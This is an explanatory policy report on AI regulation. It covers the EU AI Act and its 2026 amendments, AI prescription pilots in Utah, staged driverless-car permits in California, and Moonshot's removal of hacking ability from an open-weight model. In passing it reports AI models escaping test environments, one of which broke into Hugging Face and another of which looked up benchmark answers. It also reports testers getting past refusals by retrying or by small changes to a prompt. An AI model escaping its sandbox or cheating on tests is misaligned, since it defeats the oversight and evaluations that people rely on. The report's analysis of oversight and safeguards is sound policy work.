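The Act bans nine practices outright. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists social scoring, collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or in schools among them. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

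High-risk uses are legal but come with duties. Some involve AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as surgical robots. Others are listed in Annex III, which includes scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs.

The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must:

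- identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them
- check that the training and test data are suitable and look for bias in them
- write technical documentation, and instructions for whoever will use the system
- make the system keep logs and let a person oversee and override it
- test its accuracy, reliability and security
- run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for doing all this consistently

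The system then needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. The provider of a hiring tool does this check itself, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that European products carry, and registers the tool in an EU database. Some other systems, including many medical devices, need an outside assessor. A hiring tool can therefore go on sale without a regulator's approval, though authorities can later demand the documents and order the tool off the market.

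Transparency duties apply to some systems whether or not they are high-risk. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, deepfakes must be labelled, and generated text, images and sound must carry a mark that software can detect.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties that don't depend on use. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July version of the US FRONTIER Act.

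### One language model, three uses

Suppose three companies build products on the same language model. The model developer's duties are the same in all three cases, but the companies' duties differ a lot.

| Use | Treatment | Similar uses with different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting films | Transparency duties only | A system that manipulates people into serious harm is banned |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Scheduling interviews is exempt |
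| Inferring employees' emotions from their voices | Banned since February 2025 | Inferring emotions from written text is outside the ban |

A bad film suggestion only wastes someone's evening, so the film company mainly has to make clear that its chatbot is a machine and mark the chatbot's text as AI-generated.

A bad ranking can keep an applicant from getting a job. In examples published by the European Commission, a tool that gives recruiters a list of the top five candidates is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because the ranking is a main input to that choice. Tools for narrow tasks, such as confirming a lawyer's bar membership or proposing interview times, are exempt. The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, for instance by giving applicants a risk score based on their finances and social media. Software that helps an applicant improve her own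 CV is outside the category altogether, because the employer doesn't control it. Some of these boundaries could still change. The Commission's classification guidelines were a draft in July 2026, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The ban on reading emotions at work covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, body movements and even typing patterns, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25*. The ban therefore stops an employer from using the model to look for anger in an employee's voice or the way she types, but not in the words of her emails, because written text doesn't count as biometric data. That is an odd result for a language model, which works mainly with words. The email tool could still be high-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate staff, and data-protection law applies as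 well.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives two reasons for the ban: employees are in a weak position to refuse, and the science behind such systems is poor. The first reason would also justify a wider ban, because employees are no freer to refuse when the software reads their emails.

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but the Commission reads them narrowly, and monitoring staff for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. A system that detects a pilot's fatigue is legal because fatigue isn't an emotion. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* notes that a call centre may track its customers' emotions. However, the same software could easily pick up the employee on the call. Hiring also counts as part of the workplace, so if the ranking tool began scoring applicants' enthusiasm from their voices, it would go from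 high-risk to banned.

### What applies in December 2026

The Commission proposed simplifying the Act in November 2025, and the amendments became law in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | In force since February 2025 |
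| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | In force since August 2026; older systems had until 2 December to start marking what they generate |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list, such as hiring | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
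| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The ranking tool in the example can therefore still go on sale without meeting any of the high-risk duties, and may never have to meet them. A provider that sells the first copy before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting these duties until it changes the design significantly. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. This gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements, so a flawed old tool could remain exempt while a better new one has to comply.

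Other changes reduce the paperwork. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and AI requirements for machinery will come through machinery safety law. Companies have to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

The new ban on sexual images is stricter than the ban on emotion recognition and works differently. It covers apps built to undress people in photographs, and ordinary image generators if they foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures and lack reasonable safeguards. Developers can comply by cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. They don't have to remove the general ability to make realistic pictures. A user breaks the rule only by using a system to make the forbidden material. The EU has banned a use partly by requiring developers to restrict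 a capability, instead of relying on the authorities to catch each user.

### Questions so far, and a small staff

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €10 billion of turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

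The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up such requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Enforcement against model developers seems to have consisted mainly of questions until then.

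National authorities will enforce most of the hiring rules, and many countries have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

### Estimates of cost, and no measurements of harm

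The best-known cost estimates are forecasts made in 2021, before the EU settled the final text or added the duties for general-purpose models. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's value.

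A company that has no quality management system would pay far more. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000. At the higher figure, a company with 50 high-risk products would pay €6,600 per product, while a start-up with a single ranking tool would pay €330,000. The 2026 amendments let more small companies use a simplified system, which should narrow this gap.

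The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, predicted that the law would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study replied that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. If the think tank's method is otherwise right, that would reduce the total to about €3 billion.

Companies have also kept products out of Europe, but the best-known cases are poor evidence of the AI Act's effects. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. That same year, Meta withheld a model that could interpret images, mainly because of uncertainty about data protection rules. Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 was also based on data protection. A fair estimate of the AI Act's harm to users would exclude delays that would have happened without it.

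Nobody can measure how much harm the high-risk duties prevent until they apply. The original bans have been in force for almost two years, but nobody appears to have measured how many employers gave up emotion recognition because of them. Employers probably lose little from the emotion recognition ban, since software that reads emotions badly isn't much use even to an honest employer.

Measuring the effect on hiring will be difficult even after 2027. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 40 of the women and 20 of the men are qualified. A tool that invites exactly the qualified applicants treats equally qualified people alike, but it invites women at twice the rate of men. A tool that invites 30 of each has to reject ten qualified women and invite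 ten unqualified men. Either tool could count as biased, depending on the definition used. Human recruiters have biases too, so a rule that makes employers abandon a ranking tool reduces discrimination only if the people who replace it are fairer.

### When nobody has chosen a use yet

Rules based on use are hard to apply to a model that can do many different tasks. A manager can paste 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best five. Under the Act, someone who turns a general system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, but the manager is unlikely to know this or to write the technical documentation, and an authority would probably never find out. The chatbot's developer doesn't have to help her comply if it has clearly stated that its system is not for high-risk uses.

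Use-based rules also miss harm that a model does before anyone has chosen a use for it. In July 2026, for example, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Legislators can list domains such as hiring or medicine, but hacking a company isn't that kind of domain. Only the Act's duties for general-purpose models address this danger.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) nevertheless want regulators to concentrate on domains, because they think tests of a model are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. They took 160 dangerous requests from a standard safety benchmark, wrote 20 versions of each with small changes that kept the meaning, such as different capitalization, and gave them to 11 language models. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one it varied by 20%.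 A model that refused to explain how to smuggle drugs might explain it after a trivial change to the prompt.

They would divide uses into two tiers. In medicine, law and other high-risk domains, a person would have to stay involved and auditors would check real-world results instead of test scores. Lower-risk uses, such as recommending content, would need only warnings and information for users.

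The experiment used fairly small open-weight models, and the best models of 2026 may be more consistent. But if the finding holds, it also creates a problem for rules based on domains. A provider has to test its ranking tool before selling it, but a trivial change to a CV might change the applicant's rank, just as a trivial change to a prompt can change whether a model refuses. This is why Stanovsky and colleagues rely on human oversight and audits, though they admit that the human may approve whatever the system suggests.

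The unreliability of tests is also a better argument against declaring a model safe than against restricting a dangerous one. A model that refuses 95 dangerous requests out of 100 may still answer the next one, but a model that writes a working exploit even once has shown it can do so, even if it does badly on other versions of the same request. A regulator can therefore act on a test that reveals a danger without trusting tests that find none.

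Restricting domains and supervising models prevent different harms. A simple program trained with far less than 10^25 operations can discriminate against job applicants, and the rules for large models would not cover it. Nor would a list of domains have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The EU is right to have both kinds of rule, but it depends heavily on developers for information about their models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The open letter that Uuk describes calls on the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

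## AI prescribing in Utah and driverless cars in California: permission to act alone, in stages

The EU AI Act will require that a person be able to override a high-risk system. Utah and California regulate human oversight in more detail. They limit how much an AI system may do before a person checks its work, and they loosen that limit in stages. Utah does this for software that prescribes drugs, and California does it for driverless cars.

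### Rating what an agent can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission*, written by staff at ExxonMobil, gives each AI agent two ratings from 1 to 5. The capability rating runs from recognising patterns (C1) to running a whole operation (C5). The permission rating sets the agent's autonomy level in a particular job:

| Permission | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
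| A1 | One small task each time someone calls it | Do the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Recommends | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carries out tasks with several steps | Supervise, and approve or reverse its actions |
| A4 | Pursues a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
| A5 | Makes and carries out decisions | Set policies in advance |

An organisation starts with the highest permission level that the agent's capability allows and asks whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation moves down a level and asks again. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. The organisation can later raise or lower the permission without testing the agent's abilities again.

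ExxonMobil uses one agent to find and repair gaps in drilling data. The agent could do the whole job alone (C4), but the company permits only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system helps oil-field engineers, who have to review about 20,000 written reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3) but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Neither example includes an error count, so they illustrate how a company might choose a level but don't show whether it chose well.

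Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. Osogami mainly worries about human extinction. Developers can recognise and exclude individually harmful actions, but thousands of harmless-looking ones may add up to a disaster. In its simplest form, the rule would allow T consecutive actions once sequences of up to T − 1 are known to carry very low risk, so an agent with a safe record at 19 actions could try 20.

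Osogami prefers this to a limit on training compute because much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation it does while working. That computation is hard to measure, since agents can store results, share them and work in parallel. A regulator can count actions more easily, and without knowing everything about the agent's surroundings.

But a good record over 19 steps may be weak evidence of how an agent will perform over 20. An agent that can choose among 100 actions at each step has 10^40 possible sequences of 20 steps, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. The rule relies on new sequences being similar to old ones. The number of steps is also a poor measure of danger when one action can do serious harm. Issuing a prescription is a single action, which is why Utah limits what an AI may prescribe as well as setting how closely physicians must watch it.

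### Renewing prescriptions

In January 2026 a company called Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. The state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a patient chooses from about 190 drugs, answers a few questions and pays $4. The AI may renew only what a physician has already prescribed, and it can't change the dose. The list contains no controlled substances.

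The evidence before launch was thin. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic gave the state data on 500 urgent care cases, in which the AI's treatment plans matched physicians' plans 99.2% of the time. But urgent care differs from renewing a drug someone has taken for years, where the main danger may be a change in health that the patient hasn't mentioned.

According to Healthesystems, the original contract had physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients before pharmacies received them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, plus state approval, before that group can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement because, if the first 250 prescriptions had been spread evenly over 190 drugs, physicians would have seen little more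 than one case of each. Utah also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, wanting more information |
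| Passed the case to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, finding the AI too cautious |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician then reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned and usually sided with the AI, which raised the figure to 97%. The second review could only raise the figure, because it excluded the 655 renewals that the first physician had approved. If second physicians had reviewed those too and objected to 5% of them, the final figure would have been about 92%. Utah requires 95% agreement in its acne pilot, a standard Doctronic would meet with the company's preferred figure of 97% but not with the first physician's 91%.

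The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and judged the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewers probably wouldn't know about it either. The state has started an independent review.

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose, but the state thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

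The state had no robust evidence of benefits at that point, because it planned to measure most of them later. Access data since then are modest. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter, according to figures from the radio station KUER that Nonalgorithmic cites. That share is far below the 72% that the AI recommended for renewal in the first five months, but the two figures probably count different things, since some patients may give up or fail an identity check before the AI reaches a decision. In August the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal, so it can't have saved physicians much work.

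In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is also an occasion to look for side effects and adjust the dose. The state kept the pilot running and set up a working group with the board. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state also did not rush to reduce the 87 overcautious referrals in every 1,000 requests, and called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. These referrals are false positives, but each one only takes some of a physician's time and delays the patient somewhat.

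### First prescriptions for acne

A second pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health start a new treatment. Adults send photographs of their face and answer questions, and the AI chooses from a short list of acne creams and gels. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The AI can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, who is pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

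According to press reports, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the AI's decisions daily, after the fact, up to the 500th patient, and later check a weekly sample. The state's description is stricter at the start and looser later. Two physicians independently approve each prescription, then reviews become weekly, and finally physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also reports that Nolla claims more than 96% agreement with clinicians in earlier cases.

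To leave the first stage, the AI needs 95% agreement and must not have missed any rule that should have stopped it. After a severe injury or a critical system failure, every case goes back to physician review. The state can end the pilot at any time, which would stop new prescriptions without affecting dermatologists or any other AI product.

Utah chose a condition for which most mistakes are easy to correct. A patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream, so a review a few days later is still useful. A review that late would be much less useful for a drug that can cause a fatal reaction within hours.

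Nolla also remains liable for harm that occurs despite the stages. Its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars it from disclaiming responsibility for medical harm in its terms of service. But Utah can waive only its own rules, and the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal approval. In July, before the acne pilot began, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme.

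### What 100 cases can reveal

If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 acne cases, they can rule out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. With a true error rate of p, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases is (1 − p)^100, which is about 5% when p is 3%. More generally, if there are no errors in n cases, the upper bound is roughly 3/n.

| Cases with no error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that an error affecting 1 in 1,000 would have appeared | Same for 1 in 10,000 |
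|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 26% |

The first 100 cases only have to justify the next 400. At the worst-case error rate of 3%, those 400 would include about 12 errors, and physicians who review every decision daily should find them quickly. The same rate would be alarming in a service with 100,000 patients, where it would mean 3,000 wrong prescriptions. The later move to sampling is the weak point, because physicians stop reviewing most cases while the data still can't rule out an error rate of 0.6%.

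The pass mark for agreement is also lenient if the state applies it to a small sample. An AI whose recommendations physicians would accept 93% of the time has a 29% chance of having at least 95 out of 100 accepted. Utah says it wants sustained agreement over hundreds of cases, which makes passing by chance less likely.

All these calculations depend on later patients resembling the first ones and on the AI staying the same, and neither is certain. Doctronic has said it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. A long record with one version is only partial evidence about the next, so the AI should return to an earlier stage after a substantial change.

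### California's permits and Cruise

California uses similar stages for driverless cars, but with far more data. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry passengers and charge them for rides.

| Stage | Who is in the car | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained safety driver | DMV |
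| Driverless testing | Nobody at the wheel, with a remote link to staff | DMV |
| Driverless passenger pilot | Passengers, who pay nothing | DMV and commission |
| Paid driverless service | Paying passengers | DMV and commission |

The agencies can also limit a company within a stage. When Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, got its first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022, it could use only 30 cars, on certain San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cars had to stay below 30 miles per hour and off the road in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

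On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars an unreasonable risk to the public and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise insisted it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by the company found that connection problems had probably kept the DMV from seeing all of it, and that employees hadn't mentioned the dragging.

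The suspension was much narrower than the recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, and Waymo's cars stayed on the road. The DMV could limit the suspension this way because it had separate permits for each company and stage, and because a car with a safety driver would have been less likely to drag someone after a crash. Cruise also had to recall the software in 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

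The DMV depended on Cruise to explain the crash. Staged permission works badly if a company can conceal evidence that would keep it from advancing to the next stage, so the permit has to require honest reporting.

The agencies have gained more options between doing nothing and suspending a permit. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, although there is no driver to fine. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather. The same proposal would require 50,000 miles of testing before a car moves to the next stage, which, like the first 100 acne patients, is enough to catch only a very bad system. Human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo operates, so a car as dangerous as the average human driver would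 have an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published the most detailed comparison in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January of that year. They took Waymo's crash data from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and compared it with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same cities.

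| Crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries in collisions between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployments in such collisions | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Suspected serious injury or death, all crash types | 85% | 39% to 99% |

The last interval is wide because Waymo had very few serious crashes. Even its lower end, 39%, would be a large improvement. By September 2025, Waymo had recorded 127 million miles and reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had.

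Waymo supplied the mileage and its employees chose the human baseline, so they had some room to make the company look good. But outsiders can recount the crashes from the federal reports. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, also not fully independent, used insurance claims instead and reached a similar result. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars.

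The average human driver is also a lenient benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison is fair if a robotaxi replaces a typical trip, but a sober professional driver would probably do better than the average.

The driverless cars' record is still too short to draw conclusions about deaths. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is the same as for the acne pilot, with miles in place of patients.

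### Why general-purpose models are harder to judge

Waymo's cars do one job, and a mile is a natural unit for measuring it. Crashes leave wreckage, injured people and insurance claims, so a company can't easily overlook them. Human drivers use the same streets, so they provide a baseline for comparison. If the cars' safety record turns bad, the DMV can withdraw permission the same day, and the company still controls every car.

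Prescribing has some of these advantages, since the task is narrow and the state can stop it. But a patient may not connect a side effect with a renewal, and Utah hasn't measured how often physicians make mistakes when they renew prescriptions. Doctronic's results suggest that physicians often disagree with one another, since second reviewers rejected most of the first reviewers' objections. A better test would assign patients at random to the AI or to ordinary care and compare their health months later.

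General-purpose models have no standard unit of use comparable to a mile of driving, because one answer may correct a comma and the next may help someone write an exploit. Developers may never find out that an attacker has used their model successfully, and there is no normal rate of AI-assisted pandemics to compare against. They can get better evidence by allowing an agent to do one task at a time, such as paying invoices below $500, because they can then count its wrong payments and compare them with those of human clerks.

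The human baseline also matters when judging a ban, because people who can't take a robotaxi will mostly travel in cars with human drivers. If humans have four injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have one, a shutdown that moves a million miles of trips to human drivers causes three additional injury crashes. A regulator that counts only the robotaxi crash it prevented would consider the shutdown a success.

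### Failures that appear only at scale

Some failures don't show up in a small pilot, however carefully people watch it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood still in the road until Waymo suspended the service. Thirty cars would hardly have overloaded the staff, so the early stages couldn't have revealed the problem. As in the economic models of limited testing, the lack of such failures in those stages was no evidence that they wouldn't happen later.

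A fault in Waymo's software can also make every car in the fleet repeat the same mistake. In Austin, the school district recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses in the autumn of 2025, and Waymo recalled the software in December. The fault did not show up in crash statistics because none of the cars had hit a child. An AI that renews prescriptions could likewise repeat one wrong assumption about two drugs for thousands of patients before anyone connected the cases.

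Simulations, deliberate attacks and tests under overload can reveal some of these failures before wider release. Capping the number of patients or cars that receive an update on the same day limits the damage from a shared fault. If one action could cause a disaster, even a very small pilot may be too risky.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Early stages rely on people to catch mistakes, and people are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was nominally at the most cautious stage of testing, with a safety driver at the wheel, but federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone.

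The problem gets worse as the AI improves. If the AI gets 2% of prescriptions wrong, a physician who reviews 50 a day sees about one error every working day. If it gets 0.1% wrong, the physician sees about one every 20 working days and may have stopped looking carefully by then.

Habitual approval also makes the evidence for the next stage less reliable. If a physician approves everything, agreement is 100%, so the AI passes Utah's 95% test more easily than it would with a careful reviewer. If reviewers miss half of all errors, finding none in 100 cases rules out only error rates above about 6%, rather than 3%. Requiring two physicians helps if neither knows the other's decision, but it helps less if both work for the company and read the same summary from the AI.

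Utah could measure this by planting errors, as airports do when they add fake images of weapons to the X-ray screens that guards watch. If the state slipped 50 dangerous renewals into the reviewers' queue and the physicians stopped only 30, it would know that a high agreement rate meant little. The planted cases would never reach a pharmacy, and they would give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

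## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing one ability before publishing a model

Utah can stop an AI prescriber, and California can take a driverless fleet off the road, because one company runs every copy. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model once people have downloaded its weights (the trained parameters). The developer can't vet its users, and people who run the model on their own machines can leave out any filters. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

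A lasting limit therefore has to be built into the model itself, ideally by keeping the model from ever learning the ability. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability this way, before publishing the weights on 4 November.

### What Moonshot removed and what it measured

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving its July model, Kimi K3, much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi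 model as fears grow* (2026).

Moonshot also trained a version without the removal, which allowed a direct comparison. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

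| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

All four scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test has only 21 tasks, or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved 17 tasks after the removal instead of 19, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

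### Why 9.5 points is not a 9.5-point fall in risk

Even if the scores are accurate, the protection the removal gives depends on what an attacker needs. The table is based on the assumptions that each score is the model's chance of exploiting any given flaw, and that success with one flaw doesn't affect the chance with the next.

| What the attacker needs | Without the removal | As released |
|---|---|---|
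| One particular exploit | 90.5% | 81% |
| Any one of three exploits | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Five exploits, all of which must work | 61% | 35% |

Removing the ability takes almost nothing from a criminal who will break into any company with a weak spot, but a lot from one who has to get through five separate defences. Attackers can also try more than three times. If all the tasks were equally hard, the released model would solve about 94% of them in five attempts, more than the other version solves in three. But extra attempts don't help with tasks the model can't do at all, and the score doesn't show how many of its failures are on such tasks.

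The released model's hacking ability is also high in absolute terms. K3 solved only a third of these tasks, yet TechInformed reported that British and American government testers judged it able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had directed it and given it initial access. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests, which used stronger defences than AISI's earlier simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had reached this level before, yet V4.1-Flash had scored higher on Moonshot's test. A test of single exploits may therefore be a poor guide to long attacks, which also require planning and persistence. Removing security data would probably leave those general skills intact.

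The removal may have done even less to prevent harm that no user intends. Constantin reports that in August, K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. This takes some technical skill, but it also takes a tendency to break rules, and Moonshot's filter didn't target that tendency.

### The missing comparison for ordinary coding

K3.1 Pro is strong at programming. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, and 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, up from 55.95% for K3. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for general ability.

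But Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro's coding only with that of K3 and competitors' models, not with that of the version trained with the security data. K3.1 Pro could be better at coding than K3 and still be worse than it would have been with that data. Moonshot has the versions trained with and without the data, so it could run the same coding tests on both to find out whether the removal made coding worse.

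Defenders lose some ability too, because a limit in the weights applies to everyone who uses the model. A filter on a hosted model can allow exceptions, such as letting a vetted bank test its own software. Moonshot could reduce the loss to defenders by keeping the unrestricted version on its own servers and offering it to security teams it has checked.

### Filtering dangerous biology

Researchers have had more success removing knowledge of dangerous biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, did something similar for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026)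 used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual words instead of whole documents.

| Experiment | Effect on the targeted knowledge | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Close to guessing on a test of dangerous biology | No loss observed |
| Chen and colleagues | Score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | No significant loss |
| Rathi and Radford | The largest model learned medicine as if it had 1/7,000 of the computing power | Smaller loss than from removing whole documents |

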